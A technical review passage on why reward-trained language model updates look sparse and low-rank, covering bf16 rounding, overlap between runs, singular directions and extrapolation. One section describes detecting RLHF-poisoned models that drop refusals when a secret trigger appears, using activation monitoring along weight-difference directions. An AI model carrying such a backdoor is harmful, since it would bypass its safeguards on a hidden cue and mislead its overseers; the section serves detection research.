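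and $o_2$ divides by $|I_2|$ instead. If the changes fell at random, $o_1$ would equal the share of all weights that the second run changed.

| What differed between the runs | Weights changed in run 1 | Weights changed in run 2 | $o_1$ (by chance) | $o_2$ (by chance) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random seed | 36.7% | 36.7% | 60.5% (36.7%) | 60.6% (36.7%) |
| Training data | 36.7% | 14.6% | 26.7% (14.6%) | 67.1% (36.7%) |
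| Seed, data and algorithm | 12.9% | 23.0% | 59.1% (23.0%) | 33.2% (12.9%) |

The last row compares a DPO run with a PRIME run from the same SFT model. Out of every 1,000 weights, DPO changed 129 and PRIME changed 230. If the two sets were unrelated, about 23% of DPO's 129, or 30 weights, would be in both. The observed overlap was 76 weights, which is 59.1% of DPO's changes but only 33% of PRIME's, because PRIME changed more weights.

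The first row is the most useful for interpreting a single comparison. Both runs applied DPO to the same model with the same data, and only the seed differed. Each run changed 367 of every 1,000 weights, but only 222 of every 1,000 changed in both, so about 40% of the weights that changed in one run did not change in the other. A researcher who finds that a particular weight changed therefore cannot assume that the reward required the change.

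The comparison with chance also assumes that every weight is equally likely to change. In bf16, smaller weights need smaller updates to change their stored values, and some matrices may receive larger updates than others. The weights changed in two runs could therefore overlap more than chance predicts, even if the runs learned unrelated things. A better baseline would draw random weights of similar size from the same matrices.

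Zhu and colleagues found a similar pattern in five models that different teams had trained by RLVR from the same 1.5-billion-parameter checkpoint, using different data and algorithms. For each pair of models, they divided the number of layer 13 weights that had changed in both by the number that had changed in at least one. The average ratio ranged from 0.55 to 0.60 across matrices, compared with 0.37 to 0.47 expected by chance. The changes were concentrated in particular rows and columns, which formed stripes when plotted. Since the stripes persisted across datasets and algorithms, they probably depend more on the starting checkpoint than on any particular reward.

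*Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* (Balashov, 2025), which has nearly the same title as the paper by Mukherjee and colleagues, should not count as an independent replication of their results. Its average ranks, retraining accuracies and overlaps match theirs to the decimal, which separate training runs would not produce. Some of its other figures conflict with each other. For example, it gives the sparsity of Eurus-2 after PRIME as 95.2% in a table and 82% to 87% in the text.

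### The search for a cause

The KL penalty made little difference to sparsity when Mukherjee and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by GRPO. It was 69.8% with the penalty and 68.8% without. SimPO, which has no KL term, also produced sparse updates. The researchers report that gradient clipping, which caps the size of each update, made little difference either. An earlier SFT stage isn't necessary for sparse updates, because DeepSeek-R1-Zero's were sparse without one.

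Training length matters more. Across 21 checkpoints from a PRIME run, sparsity fell and then levelled off near 80%. By the end, about 20% of the weights differed from their original values, another 8% had changed and then returned to them, and 72% had never changed. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that longer training would make little further difference, because DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained for more than 20 times as many steps and its sparsity was still 86%. But that model is far larger, and they also observe that larger models tend to have sparser updates.

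Zhu and colleagues examined more closely comparable models. Three models trained by RLVR from the same 1.5-billion-parameter checkpoint kept 45.5% to 53.8% of their weights unchanged. A fourth, trained for more than 3,000 steps on more varied data, kept 38.4% unchanged, and its successor kept 36.3%. The data and algorithms also differed, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training length, but it gives no sign that the unchanged share stops falling near 80%.

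Mukherjee and colleagues favour another explanation, that updates are sparse when the training answers resemble what the model would already write. They call such data in-distribution, and test the idea by combining different types of data with different types of training. Rejection sampling, in which a model learns by SFT from its own correct answers, left 91.2% of the weights of Qwen2.5-Math-7B unchanged, more than most of the reward-trained models in the first table. An iterative version left 69.4% unchanged. DPO on out-of-distribution data, with no earlier SFT on similar data, left only about 7% unchanged.

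These results suggest that a sparse update is not a reliable sign of reward training, because SFT can produce one and preference optimisation may not. The control arm described earlier uses rejection sampling, so its update will probably be sparse too.

The explanation is less certain. Mukherjee and colleagues classify the data as in- or out-of-distribution according to how each run was set up, and several of the runs come from different developers with different settings. Zhu and colleagues found that raising the learning rate largely removed the sparsity, and they attribute much of it to updates too small to change a bf16 value. A weight's stored value can therefore stay the same even when training has changed the optimiser's more precise 32-bit copy. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) examined a GRPO run in which only 0.54% of these 32-bit weights stayed the same after a step.

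The choice of optimiser also has a large effect on the count. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Adam?*, trained Qwen3-8B by GRPO on mathematics problems, once with AdamW and once with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD). AdamW rescales the step for each weight separately, while SGD multiplies every gradient by the same learning rate. AdamW left 91.30% of the weights unchanged and SGD left 99.99%. Average scores on six benchmarks were nearly the same. With short answers, AdamW scored 55.6% and SGD 55.8%, and with longer answers they scored 69.5% and 70.0%. Two runs with the same reward can achieve similar accuracy while the number of changed weights differs several hundredfold, so the count is a poor measure of how much a model has learned.

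### What "a small subnetwork" does not mean

Even a "small" subnetwork can contain many weights. In Tulu 3 8B, DPO changed 18.6% of the weights, or about 1.5 billion, by more than the tolerance. The changed weights are scattered through almost every matrix in every layer, so the subnetwork is not a module that a researcher could remove and study separately. If the changes were spread evenly, a neuron with 4,096 input weights would have about 760 changed ones, and almost every neuron would be affected.

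Although the difference between the checkpoints is sparse, the trained model has about as many non-zero weights as before and takes the same amount of compute to run.

The results also don't show which weights produce which behaviour, because the mask marks every weight that training changed, across all types of prompt in the data. Finding the weights responsible for, say, refusing a harmful request would require adding only part of the difference to the starting checkpoint and checking which behaviours appeared. The retraining test always used all the marked weights together, so it can't separate their effects.

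Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that sparse updates may help explain why reinforcement learning preserves a model's existing abilities better than SFT does. This is plausible, but counting changed weights doesn't measure how far each weight moved or what it does. Even a sparse update reaches nearly every neuron, so it can alter activations throughout the network.

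## Why most stored weights look unchanged

Researchers count unchanged weights by comparing stored values, which are usually in bf16. This format is so coarse that rounding often erases the small updates from reward training. A weight can therefore look unchanged even if the optimiser updated it at every step.

### How rounding hides a small step

A bf16 number has one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and seven for the fraction. The seven fraction bits give 128 values between each power of two and the next, so the gap between neighbouring values grows with the size of the weight. Between 1/64 (about 0.016) and 1/32 (about 0.031), the gap is 1/8,192, or about 0.00012.

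The bf16 value nearest to 0.02 is about 0.02002, and the next value up is about 0.02014. A weight stored as 0.02002 must rise past the halfway point, about 0.02008, to round up to the next value. A step of one millionth takes it to 0.020021, which rounds back to 0.02002. If the optimiser kept only the bf16 value, it would lose every such step.

Mixed-precision training, the usual method, avoids this loss. The optimiser keeps a 32-bit master copy of each weight, precise enough to record a change of one millionth, and the software rounds that copy to bf16 before each pass through the model. Steps in the same direction add up in the master copy. The model keeps computing with the old bf16 value until, after about sixty steps, the total exceeds half the gap between neighbouring bf16 values and the weight jumps to 0.02014.

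Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, work out how often this happens. Adam, the optimiser that AdamW extends, divides a running average of a weight's gradients by the square root of a running average of their squares. Large gradients therefore don't produce large steps, and a typical step is about as large as the learning rate $\eta$. Miahi and Belilovsky prove an upper limit of

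$$|\Delta w|\le\eta\sqrt{\frac{1-\beta_1}{1-\beta_2}}$$

once training is well under way, where $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ set how slowly the two averages forget. The limit is $10\eta$ for PyTorch's default values and about $1.4\eta$ for the values common in language model training.

A single update changes a bf16 weight $w$ only if the update exceeds roughly $|w|/256$. At a learning rate of $3\times10^{-6}$, a typical update is too small to change any weight with a magnitude above about 0.0008. In five open models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, 95% to 98% of the weights are larger than that. When Miahi and Belilovsky trained these models with GRPO, about 99% of the bf16 weights stayed the same from one step to the next. About 99% of the weights had non-zero gradients, so a lack of training signal doesn't explain why so few changed.

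Rounding explains only part of the figure. The median weight in Qwen2.5-1.5B is about 0.018. If every step moved a weight of that size by the learning rate, $3\times10^{-6}$, in the same direction, its stored value would change every 41 steps, so about 2.5% of such weights would change at each step. In a run of this model with a 32-bit master copy, fewer than 0.6% of all stored weights changed at each step. Many steps must therefore cancel one another or be smaller than the learning rate.

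### A test that scales with the weight

The fixed tolerance of $10^{-5}$ misses changes only in small weights, which are also the ones that change most easily. Below about 0.002, neighbouring bf16 values are less than $10^{-5}$ apart, so a weight can move to the next value and still count as unchanged. Above 0.002, the gap is at least $1.5\times10^{-5}$, so the test detects every stored change.

In their relative test, Zhu and colleagues count a weight as unchanged if

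$$|w'-w|\le 0.001\cdot\max(|w|,|w'|)$$

where $w$ and $w'$ are its values before and after training. Two different bf16 values (other than zero and extremely small numbers) always differ by more than 0.39% of the larger one, so for two bf16 files the test amounts to checking for exact equality. If a checkpoint holds 32-bit values, the researcher should round them to bf16 first, or nearly every weight will differ.

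The share of weights counted as unchanged can depend heavily on the test. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity Curse*, applied the tolerance of $10^{-5}$ to two models that Zhu and colleagues had also measured. They found 77.4% of weights unchanged in DeepScaleR and 70.3% in DeepCoder, while the relative test gives 53.8% and 45.5%. This gap of about 24 points is surprisingly large, because the fixed tolerance misses changes only in weights below 0.002. Judging by the weight sizes that Miahi and Belilovsky report, only about 6% to 12% of weights in their five models are that small. The model that DeepScaleR and DeepCoder started from may have more small weights, or the two teams may have compared files in different formats.

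SFT still changes more weights than RLVR under the relative test, but the ranges given earlier come from many different models. In the most closely matched pair, the two models were trained separately from Qwen3-14B-Base and reached similar math scores. SFT left 18.8% of weights unchanged, while RLVR left 68.3% unchanged.

### One step compared with a whole run

*SparseRL-Sync* compares the master copy with the bf16 copy in a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The training system regularly sends new weights to the machines that generate answers. Across five reinforcement learning set-ups, between 99.4% and 99.7% of the 32-bit weights changed from one transfer to the next, but only 0.6% to 0.7% of the bf16 weights did. For GRPO, the paper also rounds the weights to other formats:

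| Format | Bits for the fraction | Weights changed per transfer |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 23 | 99.46% |
| FP16 | 10 | 2.43% |
| bf16 | 7 | 0.61% |
| FP8 | 2 or 3 | 0.07% |

The training is the same in every row, so the differences come from rounding alone.

These percentages describe a single transfer and can't be compared with counts over a whole run. If 0.6% of the weights changed each time and none changed twice, training would reach every weight within about 170 transfers. In practice, many of the same weights change repeatedly. By the tenth transfer in the GRPO run, about 72% to 77% of the changed positions in most matrices had also changed earlier, although the earlier transfers together can't have changed more than about 7% of the weights. Small weights would change repeatedly because they need little movement, and so would weights whose master copy keeps crossing a nearby halfway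 point. About 99% of weights can therefore stay the same at each step while only 38.4% stay the same over a run of more than 3,000 steps, as in one of the models that Zhu and colleagues measured.

The learning rate has the strongest influence on how many weights change at each step. When Miahi and Belilovsky raised it, more weights changed per step. The same effect appeared in their ordinary runs, where the learning rate rose from zero over the first 20 steps. The share of weights unchanged at each step fell to about 98% as the rate reached its full value, then rose to between 99% and 99.5% as Adam's averages settled. The learning-rate experiment by Zhu and colleagues is consistent with this effect over whole runs.

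According to Miahi and Belilovsky, reinforcement learning usually needs lower learning rates than SFT, and their own runs became unstable above about $5\times10^{-6}$. Some of the gap between SFT and RLVR in how many stored weights change may therefore reflect the learning rates that developers chose. Comparing published checkpoints from different teams can't separate this effect from that of the reward.

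Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, repeated their training in 32-bit precision throughout instead of bf16. The resulting models had identical performance but no update sparsity. The sparsity therefore came from bf16 and wasn't needed to learn the task.

Shenfeld and colleagues mainly wanted to explain why reinforcement learning damages old abilities less than SFT does. Mukherjee and colleagues had linked this difference to sparse updates. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a small network to classify images of clothing and to tell even digits from odd ones. They then trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much worse it became at classifying clothing. The KL divergence between the original and the further-trained network, measured on the digits, predicted this decline closely ($R^2=0.96$). Three measures of how far the weights had moved predicted it much less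 well ($R^2=0.34$ to $0.58$). In language models, the fit with KL divergence was weaker ($R^2=0.71$). Together with the 32-bit result, these findings make sparsity an unlikely reason for reinforcement learning's better retention.

### Three proposed causes

Zhu and colleagues agree that rounding makes the updates look sparse but argue that it can't be the only cause, because the master copy lets small steps add up. In their account, on-policy training keeps each step small, the structure of the pretrained weights determines where the steps go, and rounding hides the smallest changes.

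The limit on each step concerns the model's output probabilities. For a small weight change $\Delta$, the KL divergence between the old and new outputs is about $\tfrac12\Delta^{\top}F\Delta$, where the Fisher information matrix $F$ measures how strongly the outputs respond to changes in each direction. If the divergence is at most $K$, and the response is at least $\mu$ in every direction the update uses, then

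$$\|\Delta\|\le\sqrt{2K/\mu}$$

approximately. Zhu and colleagues argue that on-policy training keeps $K$ small even without a KL penalty, because most algorithms clip the update once a token's probability has moved too far from its previous value. The bound applies to one step, however, and thousands of small steps can still add up to a large change. It is also loose in directions where $\mu$ is close to zero.

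Adding an update $\Delta W$ to a pretrained weight matrix $W_0$ shifts each singular value by at most $\|\Delta W\|_2$, the largest singular value of $\Delta W$. It rotates the space of the top $k$ singular directions by an angle whose sine is at most $\|\Delta W\|_2/\gamma_k$, where $\gamma_k$ is the gap between singular values $k$ and $k+1$. A small update therefore leaves the dominant structure mostly intact. But these bounds also hold for a random update of the same size, so they don't show that RLVR avoids the dominant directions. Zhu and colleagues propose that RLVR does avoid them and favours directions that only weakly affect the model's behaviour.

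They tested this by comparing matrices before and after training. RLVR left the singular values almost the same and rotated the top directions only slightly, while SFT changed both much more. *On the Geometry of On-Policy Distillation* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the measurements on Qwen3-8B. In a representative layer, the top directions rotated by less than 0.5° after RLVR and by more than 10° after SFT. The relative shift in the singular values was around $10^{-5}$ after RLVR and $10^{-3}$ after SFT. Part of this difference must come from the size of the updates, since smaller updates can't rotate the top directions as far. Adding random updates of the same sizes would show how much of the difference comes from the direction of the updates.

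Zhu and colleagues also looked at individual weights. They rebuilt each pretrained matrix from its largest singular directions and called the largest entries of the result "principal weights". RLVR changed fewer of these than expected by chance, and more of the weights closest to zero. Rounding could also produce this pattern, because principal weights tend to be large, and large weights need bigger updates to change in bf16. When the researchers excluded the principal weights that were close to zero, the overlap between principal weights and changed weights fell further, as we would also expect from rounding.

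In one direct test, researchers altered the pretrained matrices of Qwen3-4B-Base without changing what the model computes. In layers 20 and 25, they rotated the value matrix of the attention block and applied a matching rotation to the output matrix, so the two rotations cancelled out. They also reordered the attention heads in layer 20. They then trained the altered model and compared the positions of its changed weights with those from a run without the alteration. The overlap fell to chance in the two altered layers and stayed high in the others.

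This is good evidence that the positions depend on the pretrained matrices as well as on the data and the reward. It is weaker evidence that training steers updates toward directions of weak response, because rotating a matrix changes the size of nearly every entry, and therefore which updates are lost to rounding. Reordering the heads also moves the weights to new positions, so a position-by-position comparison would show a mismatch even if training had changed the same heads.

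### How strong the overlap between runs is

In Zhu and colleagues' comparison of five RLVR models, the sets of weights changed in different runs overlapped moderately, and more than expected by chance. The number of weights changed in both of two runs, divided by the number changed in either, averaged about 0.58, against about 0.43 by chance. The chance value corresponds to two unrelated runs that each change about 600 of every 1,000 weights and share about 360 of them. At 0.58, the runs share about 440, so about 160 of the 600 weights changed in one run stay the same in the other.

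Weight size could explain most of the overlap between the weights that two runs change. Suppose that a matrix's weights follow a bell curve around zero, that each run moves every weight by a random amount drawn from another bell curve, and that the stored value changes when the movement exceeds a fixed fraction of the weight's size. The updates in this model are random and unrelated between the two runs. If each run changes 60% of the weights, the overlap is still about 0.55, because the small weights change in both runs.

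We can check this crude model against measurements by Shen and colleagues. Besides SFT and RLVR, they studied on-policy distillation, in which the language model writes its own answers and a stronger teacher model guides it at every token. They report what share of the changed weights were among the 30% of weights closest to zero, and from this we can calculate how often small and large weights changed.

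| Training | All weights changed | Smallest 30% changed | Predicted from size | Other 70% changed | Predicted from size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 93% | 99% | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| On-policy distillation | 46% | 83% | 83% | 31% | 31% |
| RLVR | 28% | 68% | 69% | 11% | 10% |

The predictions use only the overall share of changed weights in each row, and all of them come within about a percentage point. The tendency for small weights to change more often after RLVR is therefore what rounding would produce if training had moved every weight by a similar random amount. Training itself could still favor certain directions as well. Zhu and colleagues also found the stripes described earlier in the same places at steps 240, 720 and 1,200 of one run. The bell-curve model doesn't include stripes, though rows or columns with unusually small weights would also look like them.

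A fair test would compare weights of equal magnitude or use the 32-bit master copies. Without such a test, the overlap between separate runs doesn't show that they find the same subnetwork.

### Same positions, different changes

Even when two runs change the same weight, one may raise it while the other lowers it. Wu and colleagues compared the full updates of two pairs of RL models, each pair trained from the same checkpoint. The cosine similarity between the paired updates was close to 0 in nearly every layer. A value of 1 means that two updates point in the same direction, and 0 means that they are perpendicular. One of the models, DeepScaleR, is also in Zhu and colleagues' table of RLVR models.

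The two findings are compatible because runs can agree moderately on which stored weights change but hardly at all on how they change. Two unrelated vectors with millions of entries are almost always close to perpendicular, so we would expect a cosine near zero if the runs had little in common. A list of changed positions is therefore a poor guide to what a model learned.

If sparse updates were self-contained modules, merging separately trained models by adding or averaging their weight updates should work well. Wu and colleagues tested this by merging two 7-billion-parameter RL models with several standard methods and evaluating the results on GSM8K. Every merged model scored below the average of the two original models. Merging two SFT models gave a score above their average, but those models started from lower accuracy, so their scores had less room to fall.

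They argue that merging fails because separate RL runs find different and fragile solutions. A simpler possible explanation for plain averaging is that the average of two perpendicular updates keeps only half of each, which may be too little to preserve what either model learned. Other merging methods don't necessarily halve the updates, so this can't explain every result.

### Training that falls between SFT and reinforcement learning

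RLVR trains on the model's own answers and usually gives one score for each whole answer. On-policy distillation also trains on the model's own answers but gives feedback on every token, so comparing the two methods helps separate the effects of these two features. Shen and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model both ways from the same SFT checkpoint, with mathematics prompts from the same source. Distillation left 51.6% of bf16 weights unchanged and RLVR left 77.2%. The earlier SFT stage, which started from the base model, had left 8.1% unchanged.

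The result for distillation varied little with the size of the teacher. For a 4-billion-parameter student, it was between 50.3% and 51.7% with teachers of 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. Across all variants, including one trained on code, it ranged from 48.6% to 57.1%. The rotation of the top singular directions was also intermediate, at around 1°.

Training on a model's own answers can therefore produce quite different amounts of stored change. Distillation produced a much larger total update than RLVR, and that difference alone would push more weights past the rounding threshold. The comparison with SFT is less controlled, because SFT started from a different checkpoint and used answers the model hadn't written.

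Distillation also shows that the number of changed weights has little to do with how many directions an update needs. Ordinary distillation changed about half the stored weights, but Shen and colleagues found that its cumulative update settled early into a small set of singular directions. When they confined later training to 16 directions per matrix, taken from an early stage of the run, distillation kept its performance. The same restriction substantially degraded SFT.

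### Which part of the subnetwork claim survives

Reward training with common settings leaves many weights in the saved bf16 file exactly the same, usually far more than SFT does. Software that runs the model from this file doesn't use the 32-bit master copy, so any difference in behaviour between two models run from such files must come from the weights whose stored values differ. In training runs over the public internet, Miahi and Belilovsky therefore sent only the changed bf16 values of a 7-billion-parameter model to the machines that generated answers. The average transfer was 108 megabytes instead of 14 gigabytes, and the receiving machines reconstructed the bf16 model exactly.

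Most weights look unchanged in the stored file, even though nearly every weight receives a gradient during training and nearly every master weight moves. Whether a change appears in the file depends largely on the weight's size, the learning rate and the number format. The unchanged weights therefore aren't an untrained part of the network.

The retraining test by Mukherjee and colleagues had no control with randomly chosen weights. Zhu and colleagues included one in their experiment on weights selected using only the starting checkpoint. The table shows the average accuracy of their 1.5-billion-parameter model on four mathematics tests after RLVR. Each share is a fraction of the weights in the model's linear layers.

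| Weights trained | Share of weights | Accuracy after 320 steps | Accuracy after 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 57.4% | 58.6% |
| Small or non-principal | 74% | 56.2% | 58.4% |
| Random choice | 74% | 55.3% | 56.9% |
| Small only | 59% | 56.7% | 57.8% |
| Non-principal only | 50% | 55.4% | 56.9% |
| Principal only | 50% | 53.8% | 55.4% |

Training a randomly chosen set of weights came within 2.1 points of full training at 320 steps and within 1.7 at 500. Choosing the weights by size and structure added only 0.9 points at 320 steps and 1.5 at 500. Many different sets of weights can therefore support most of the same learning, so the fact that one set changed in a particular run doesn't show that it is the one subnetwork responsible. The poor result for the principal weights fits the proposal that RLVR works best outside the dominant directions. Rounding could also explain it,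 because principal weights tend to be large and updates to them more often fail to change the bf16 copy that the model computes with.

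## Rank and directions of the weight difference

Counting the changed weights doesn't show whether the changes form a simple pattern. Researchers look for patterns with the singular value decomposition, and their results seem to conflict. Mukherjee and colleagues found that the update matrices have nearly full rank. But *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (Cai, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports that one direction per matrix accounts for nearly all of the improvement in reasoning.

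### Numerical rank and effective rank

A weight update can have full rank and still lie mostly along a few directions, because the rank counts every singular value above zero, however small. Suppose a 1,000 by 1,000 update has one singular value of 10 and 999 of 0.1. Its rank is 1,000. The squared singular values add up to 109.99, and the first contributes 100, so one direction accounts for 91% of the total. "Effective rank" refers to several measures that give small singular values little weight. One of them, the stable rank, divides the sum of the squares by the largest square, which gives 1.1 here.

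Rounding can also raise the rank. In an invented example, training adds this update to a matrix of whole numbers, and the storage format keeps only whole numbers:

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.9&0.6\\0.6&0.4\end{pmatrix}\;\longrightarrow\;\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The original update has a rank of 1, because its second row is two-thirds of its first. The stored update has a rank of 2, with singular values of about 1.62 and 0.62, compared with 1.3 and 0 for the original. In bf16, rounding can raise the rank in the same way across thousands of rows, so it may explain part of the nearly full rank that Mukherjee and colleagues found.

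Real updates are much less concentrated than in the 91% example. Cai and colleagues found that in a model trained with DAPO, the first direction has on average 19.3% of the update's norm, or about 4% of its squared norm. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (Ye, Dang and colleagues, 2026) also reports that the effective rank of RLVR updates remains substantial. The claim about one direction is therefore about its effect on test scores, not its share of the update.

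### Keeping one direction per matrix

To test the first direction, Cai and colleagues took the difference $\Delta W$ for each matrix and kept only its largest component, $\sigma_1u_1v_1^{\top}$. They scaled this component up to match the norm of $\Delta W$, roughly a fivefold increase for DAPO, and added it to the starting checkpoint. They did this for models with up to 32 billion parameters, trained with PPO, GRPO, DAPO and related algorithms. On average, the resulting models reached 99.17% of the fully trained models' accuracy.

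The paper's abstract describes this as recovering over 99% of the gains, but the figure is a ratio of two accuracies, so it includes what the model could already do before RLVR. *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3-8B-Base scored 73.9% on MATH, a set of competition problems, before RLVR and 88.5% afterwards. By the same ratio, the model before RLVR would already be credited with 84% of the gains.

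Cai and colleagues also ran the test on models trained by other methods. The last column gives accuracy on 500 MATH problems as a percentage of the fully trained model's accuracy.

| Training | Average norm of the update | First direction's share of the norm | Relative accuracy, first direction only |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO | 0.01 | 19.3% | 100% |
| DPO | 0.79 | 11.4% | 62.3% |
| On-policy distillation | 1.46 | 10.5% | 56.4% |
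| SFT | 10.75 | 7.7% | 2.5% |
| Ordinary distillation | 21.24 | 12.6% | 1.5% |

They conclude that the dominance of one direction is distinctive of reinforcement learning. But the larger the update, the lower the relative accuracy. SFT's relative accuracy of 2.5% also means that the model solved at most 2.5% of the problems, far below its starting checkpoint, Qwen3-8B-Base, which can solve most problems of this kind. The SFT update is about a thousand times larger than the DAPO update, and the test concentrates all of it in one direction per matrix. This could break the model even if the useful part of the SFT update were simple. Shrinking the SFT update to the size of the DAPO update before the test would give a fairer control.

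Cai and colleagues found that adding other directions with large singular values, one at a time, also improved accuracy, though less than adding the first direction. Even one direction per matrix adds up to 252 directions in a model with 36 layers and seven matrices per layer.

One of their experiments suggests why so little of the update may be enough. They gave the model from before reward training the first 20 tokens of an answer written by the one-direction model and let it continue. Its accuracy approached that of the fully trained model. This fits Meng and colleagues' finding that RLVR changes predictions most at the start of an answer. If much of the gain comes from starting an answer differently, a simple change to the weights could produce it.

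To examine what the other directions do, Ye and colleagues took four models trained only by RLVR, replaced each update with its enlarged first direction, and tested instruction following, general knowledge and safety. Fifteen of the 16 scores fell, by 2.6 to 7.2 points. Ye and colleagues infer that the discarded directions preserve these abilities.

Enlarging the first direction could also have caused the damage. On the safety test, Qwen2.5-7B-R1 scored 77.4% and its one-direction version scored 73.2%. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which appears to be the model R1 was trained from, scored 78.3%. Only removing part of an update would usually bring a model closer to its starting point, but the one-direction version's score was further away. Either the enlargement did harm, or the discarded directions had been cancelling a harmful effect of the first. Testing the first direction at its original size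 would help distinguish these explanations.

In another experiment, Ye and colleagues discarded all directions but the first during training. Every ten steps of GRPO, they replaced the accumulated update with its first direction, scaled up. The training reward was much lower than in an ordinary run, but test accuracy was only slightly lower. They conclude that the other directions mostly help with the training problems and add little on new ones.

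The argument that these directions aren't random noise is weaker. It relies on the smaller singular values declining almost linearly, but the singular values of a square matrix of independent random numbers decline in much the same way.

The form of the gradient also does not explain why one direction should dominate. For each token, the gradient of a weight matrix has rank one because it is the product of an error signal and the layer's input. Ye and colleagues cite this to support the one-direction finding. But an average over many tokens can have any rank, and SFT gradients have the same form.

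### One direction over time

Wei and colleagues also call RLVR updates "rank-1", but they mean something different. They saved a checkpoint after every training step and computed each matrix's difference from the start. They then flattened each difference into one long row, stacked the rows, and took the singular value decomposition of the stack. If the stack has a rank of 1, then

$$\Delta W_t=c_t\,V$$

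where $V$ is a fixed matrix and only the number $c_t$ changes with the step $t$. All the weights then move along a straight line, but $V$ itself can have any rank. An update equal to $t$ times the identity matrix, for example, has a rank of 1 in this sense, while each difference has full rank.

Wei and colleagues trained three Qwen models with GRPO on MATH for 500 steps. For most matrices, $c_t$ grew almost linearly ($R^2>0.98$). They estimated $V$ and the growth rate from the first 15% or 20% of the steps and extrapolated to a later checkpoint without further training.

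| Model | MATH accuracy before training | After full RLVR | Extrapolated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 48.2% | 71.5% | 71.6% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 64.0% | 85.5% | 85.6% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 73.9% | 88.5% | 87.4% |

The extrapolated checkpoints recovered all of the gain for the two smaller models and 92% of it for the largest.

The path can look straight in this analysis even if the training steps are random. Suppose every step moved the weights by the same distance in a new random direction. With millions of weights, such steps are almost perpendicular to one another, and we can calculate what the same analysis would find. The table compares the calculated results with the measurements for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. The predictions in the last four rows use only the first 75 steps.

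| Quantity | Measured | Random steps |
|---|---|---|
| First direction's share of variance among the top five (one matrix) | 81% | 84% |
| $R^2$ of the straight-line fit | above 0.98 for most matrices | 0.96 |
| Cosine of predicted and actual update, step 100 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| Cosine of predicted and actual update, step 500 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Predicted size divided by actual size, step 100 | 1.26 | 1.17 |
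| Predicted size divided by actual size, step 500 | 2.70 | 2.47 |

Most of the movement could therefore be close to random, and a path that looks nearly straight isn't good evidence of a simple learning process. The accuracy results are better evidence. Extrapolating from the same 75 steps gave 67.8% on MATH at step 100 and 71.6% at step 500. Going further in a purely random direction wouldn't improve accuracy, so the early updates must contain a consistent useful component.

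A cosine of 0.35 also means that the extrapolated model's weights are quite different from those of the trained model, although the two are about equally accurate. Extrapolation can overshoot. For Qwen3-4B-Base, extrapolating from 125 steps to step 1,000 reduced accuracy to 50.9%, below that of the untrained model. Wei and colleagues didn't run SFT for comparison, so their results don't show whether this behaviour is specific to RLVR.

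### Giving the directions a meaning

Singular directions are lists of numbers, so researchers need a way to connect them to behaviour. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, do this by finding text that produces unusual activations along them. They use the output directions $u_i$ with the largest singular values, because $\Delta W$ can have the greatest effect in these directions. Their method works as follows:

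1. In every layer, compute the difference for the two matrices that write to the residual stream, one in the attention block and one in the MLP block.
2. Take the top 20 output directions of each, which gives 40 per layer.
3. Run the fine-tuned model on ordinary conversations and record the lowest and highest cosine similarity between any token's activation and each direction.
4. Flag a new input if any token falls outside the recorded range for any direction, then widen the range to include it.

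The method needs no examples of the behaviour it is meant to detect. Its false alarms become rarer as the range widens. If $n$ inputs come from the same source, the last one has at most a $1/n$ chance of setting a new maximum for a given direction, and likewise for a new minimum. With $t$ directions, the false alarm rate is at most about $2t/n$. A 32-layer model has 1,280 directions, so this limit falls below 1% after about 256,000 inputs.

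In the most relevant test, Zhong and Raghunathan tested the method on five models that Rando and colleagues had trained by RLHF with PPO on poisoned data. These models refuse harmful requests unless the prompt contains a secret trigger. The method flagged 99.8% of answers to prompts with the trigger and wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary conversations. A simpler method, which measures how much the two models' activations differ, detected between 11.5% and 97.4% of the triggered answers, depending on the model, at a false alarm rate of 2%.

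Zhong and Raghunathan also tested backdoors added by SFT. They report detection rates of 93% to 100% across all nine set-ups, but their table includes a LoRA model for which the method flagged only 66.7% of answers. They suspect that the ordinary conversations contained that model's trigger words, and detection improved when they repeated the test with other triggers.

In one of the poisoned RLHF models, a direction that cleanly separated prompts with the trigger from those without it ranked twelfth by singular value in its matrix. Keeping only the first direction of each matrix would have discarded it, and a mathematics test would not have shown that it was missing.

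The same directions can help audit a model when nobody knows what to look for. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through the chat versions of OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each direction, a language model summarised the ten conversations with the highest similarity and the ten with the lowest. The summaries mentioned emoji for 26 of Qwen's directions, two of Llama's and one of OLMo's. On 50 prompts where emoji would be appropriate, Qwen used them in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. Qwen had the most emoji directions and used emoji most often, but OLMo used them more often than Llama despite having fewer such directions, so the number of directions is only a rough guide to usage. The comparisons start from base models, so they include the effects of SFT.

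### Adding and subtracting the difference

Weight arithmetic uses the whole difference instead of separating it into directions. If $\theta^0$ and $\theta^1$ are the weights before and after training, a researcher can build the model

$$\theta=\theta^0+\alpha(\theta^1-\theta^0)$$

and test it. Setting $\alpha$ to 0 gives the starting checkpoint and setting it to 1 gives the trained model. Larger values exaggerate the change, and negative values reverse it. In a single linear layer with a fixed input, the change in output is exactly proportional to $\alpha$. A whole network is nonlinear, so its behaviour need not follow this rule, especially for large values.

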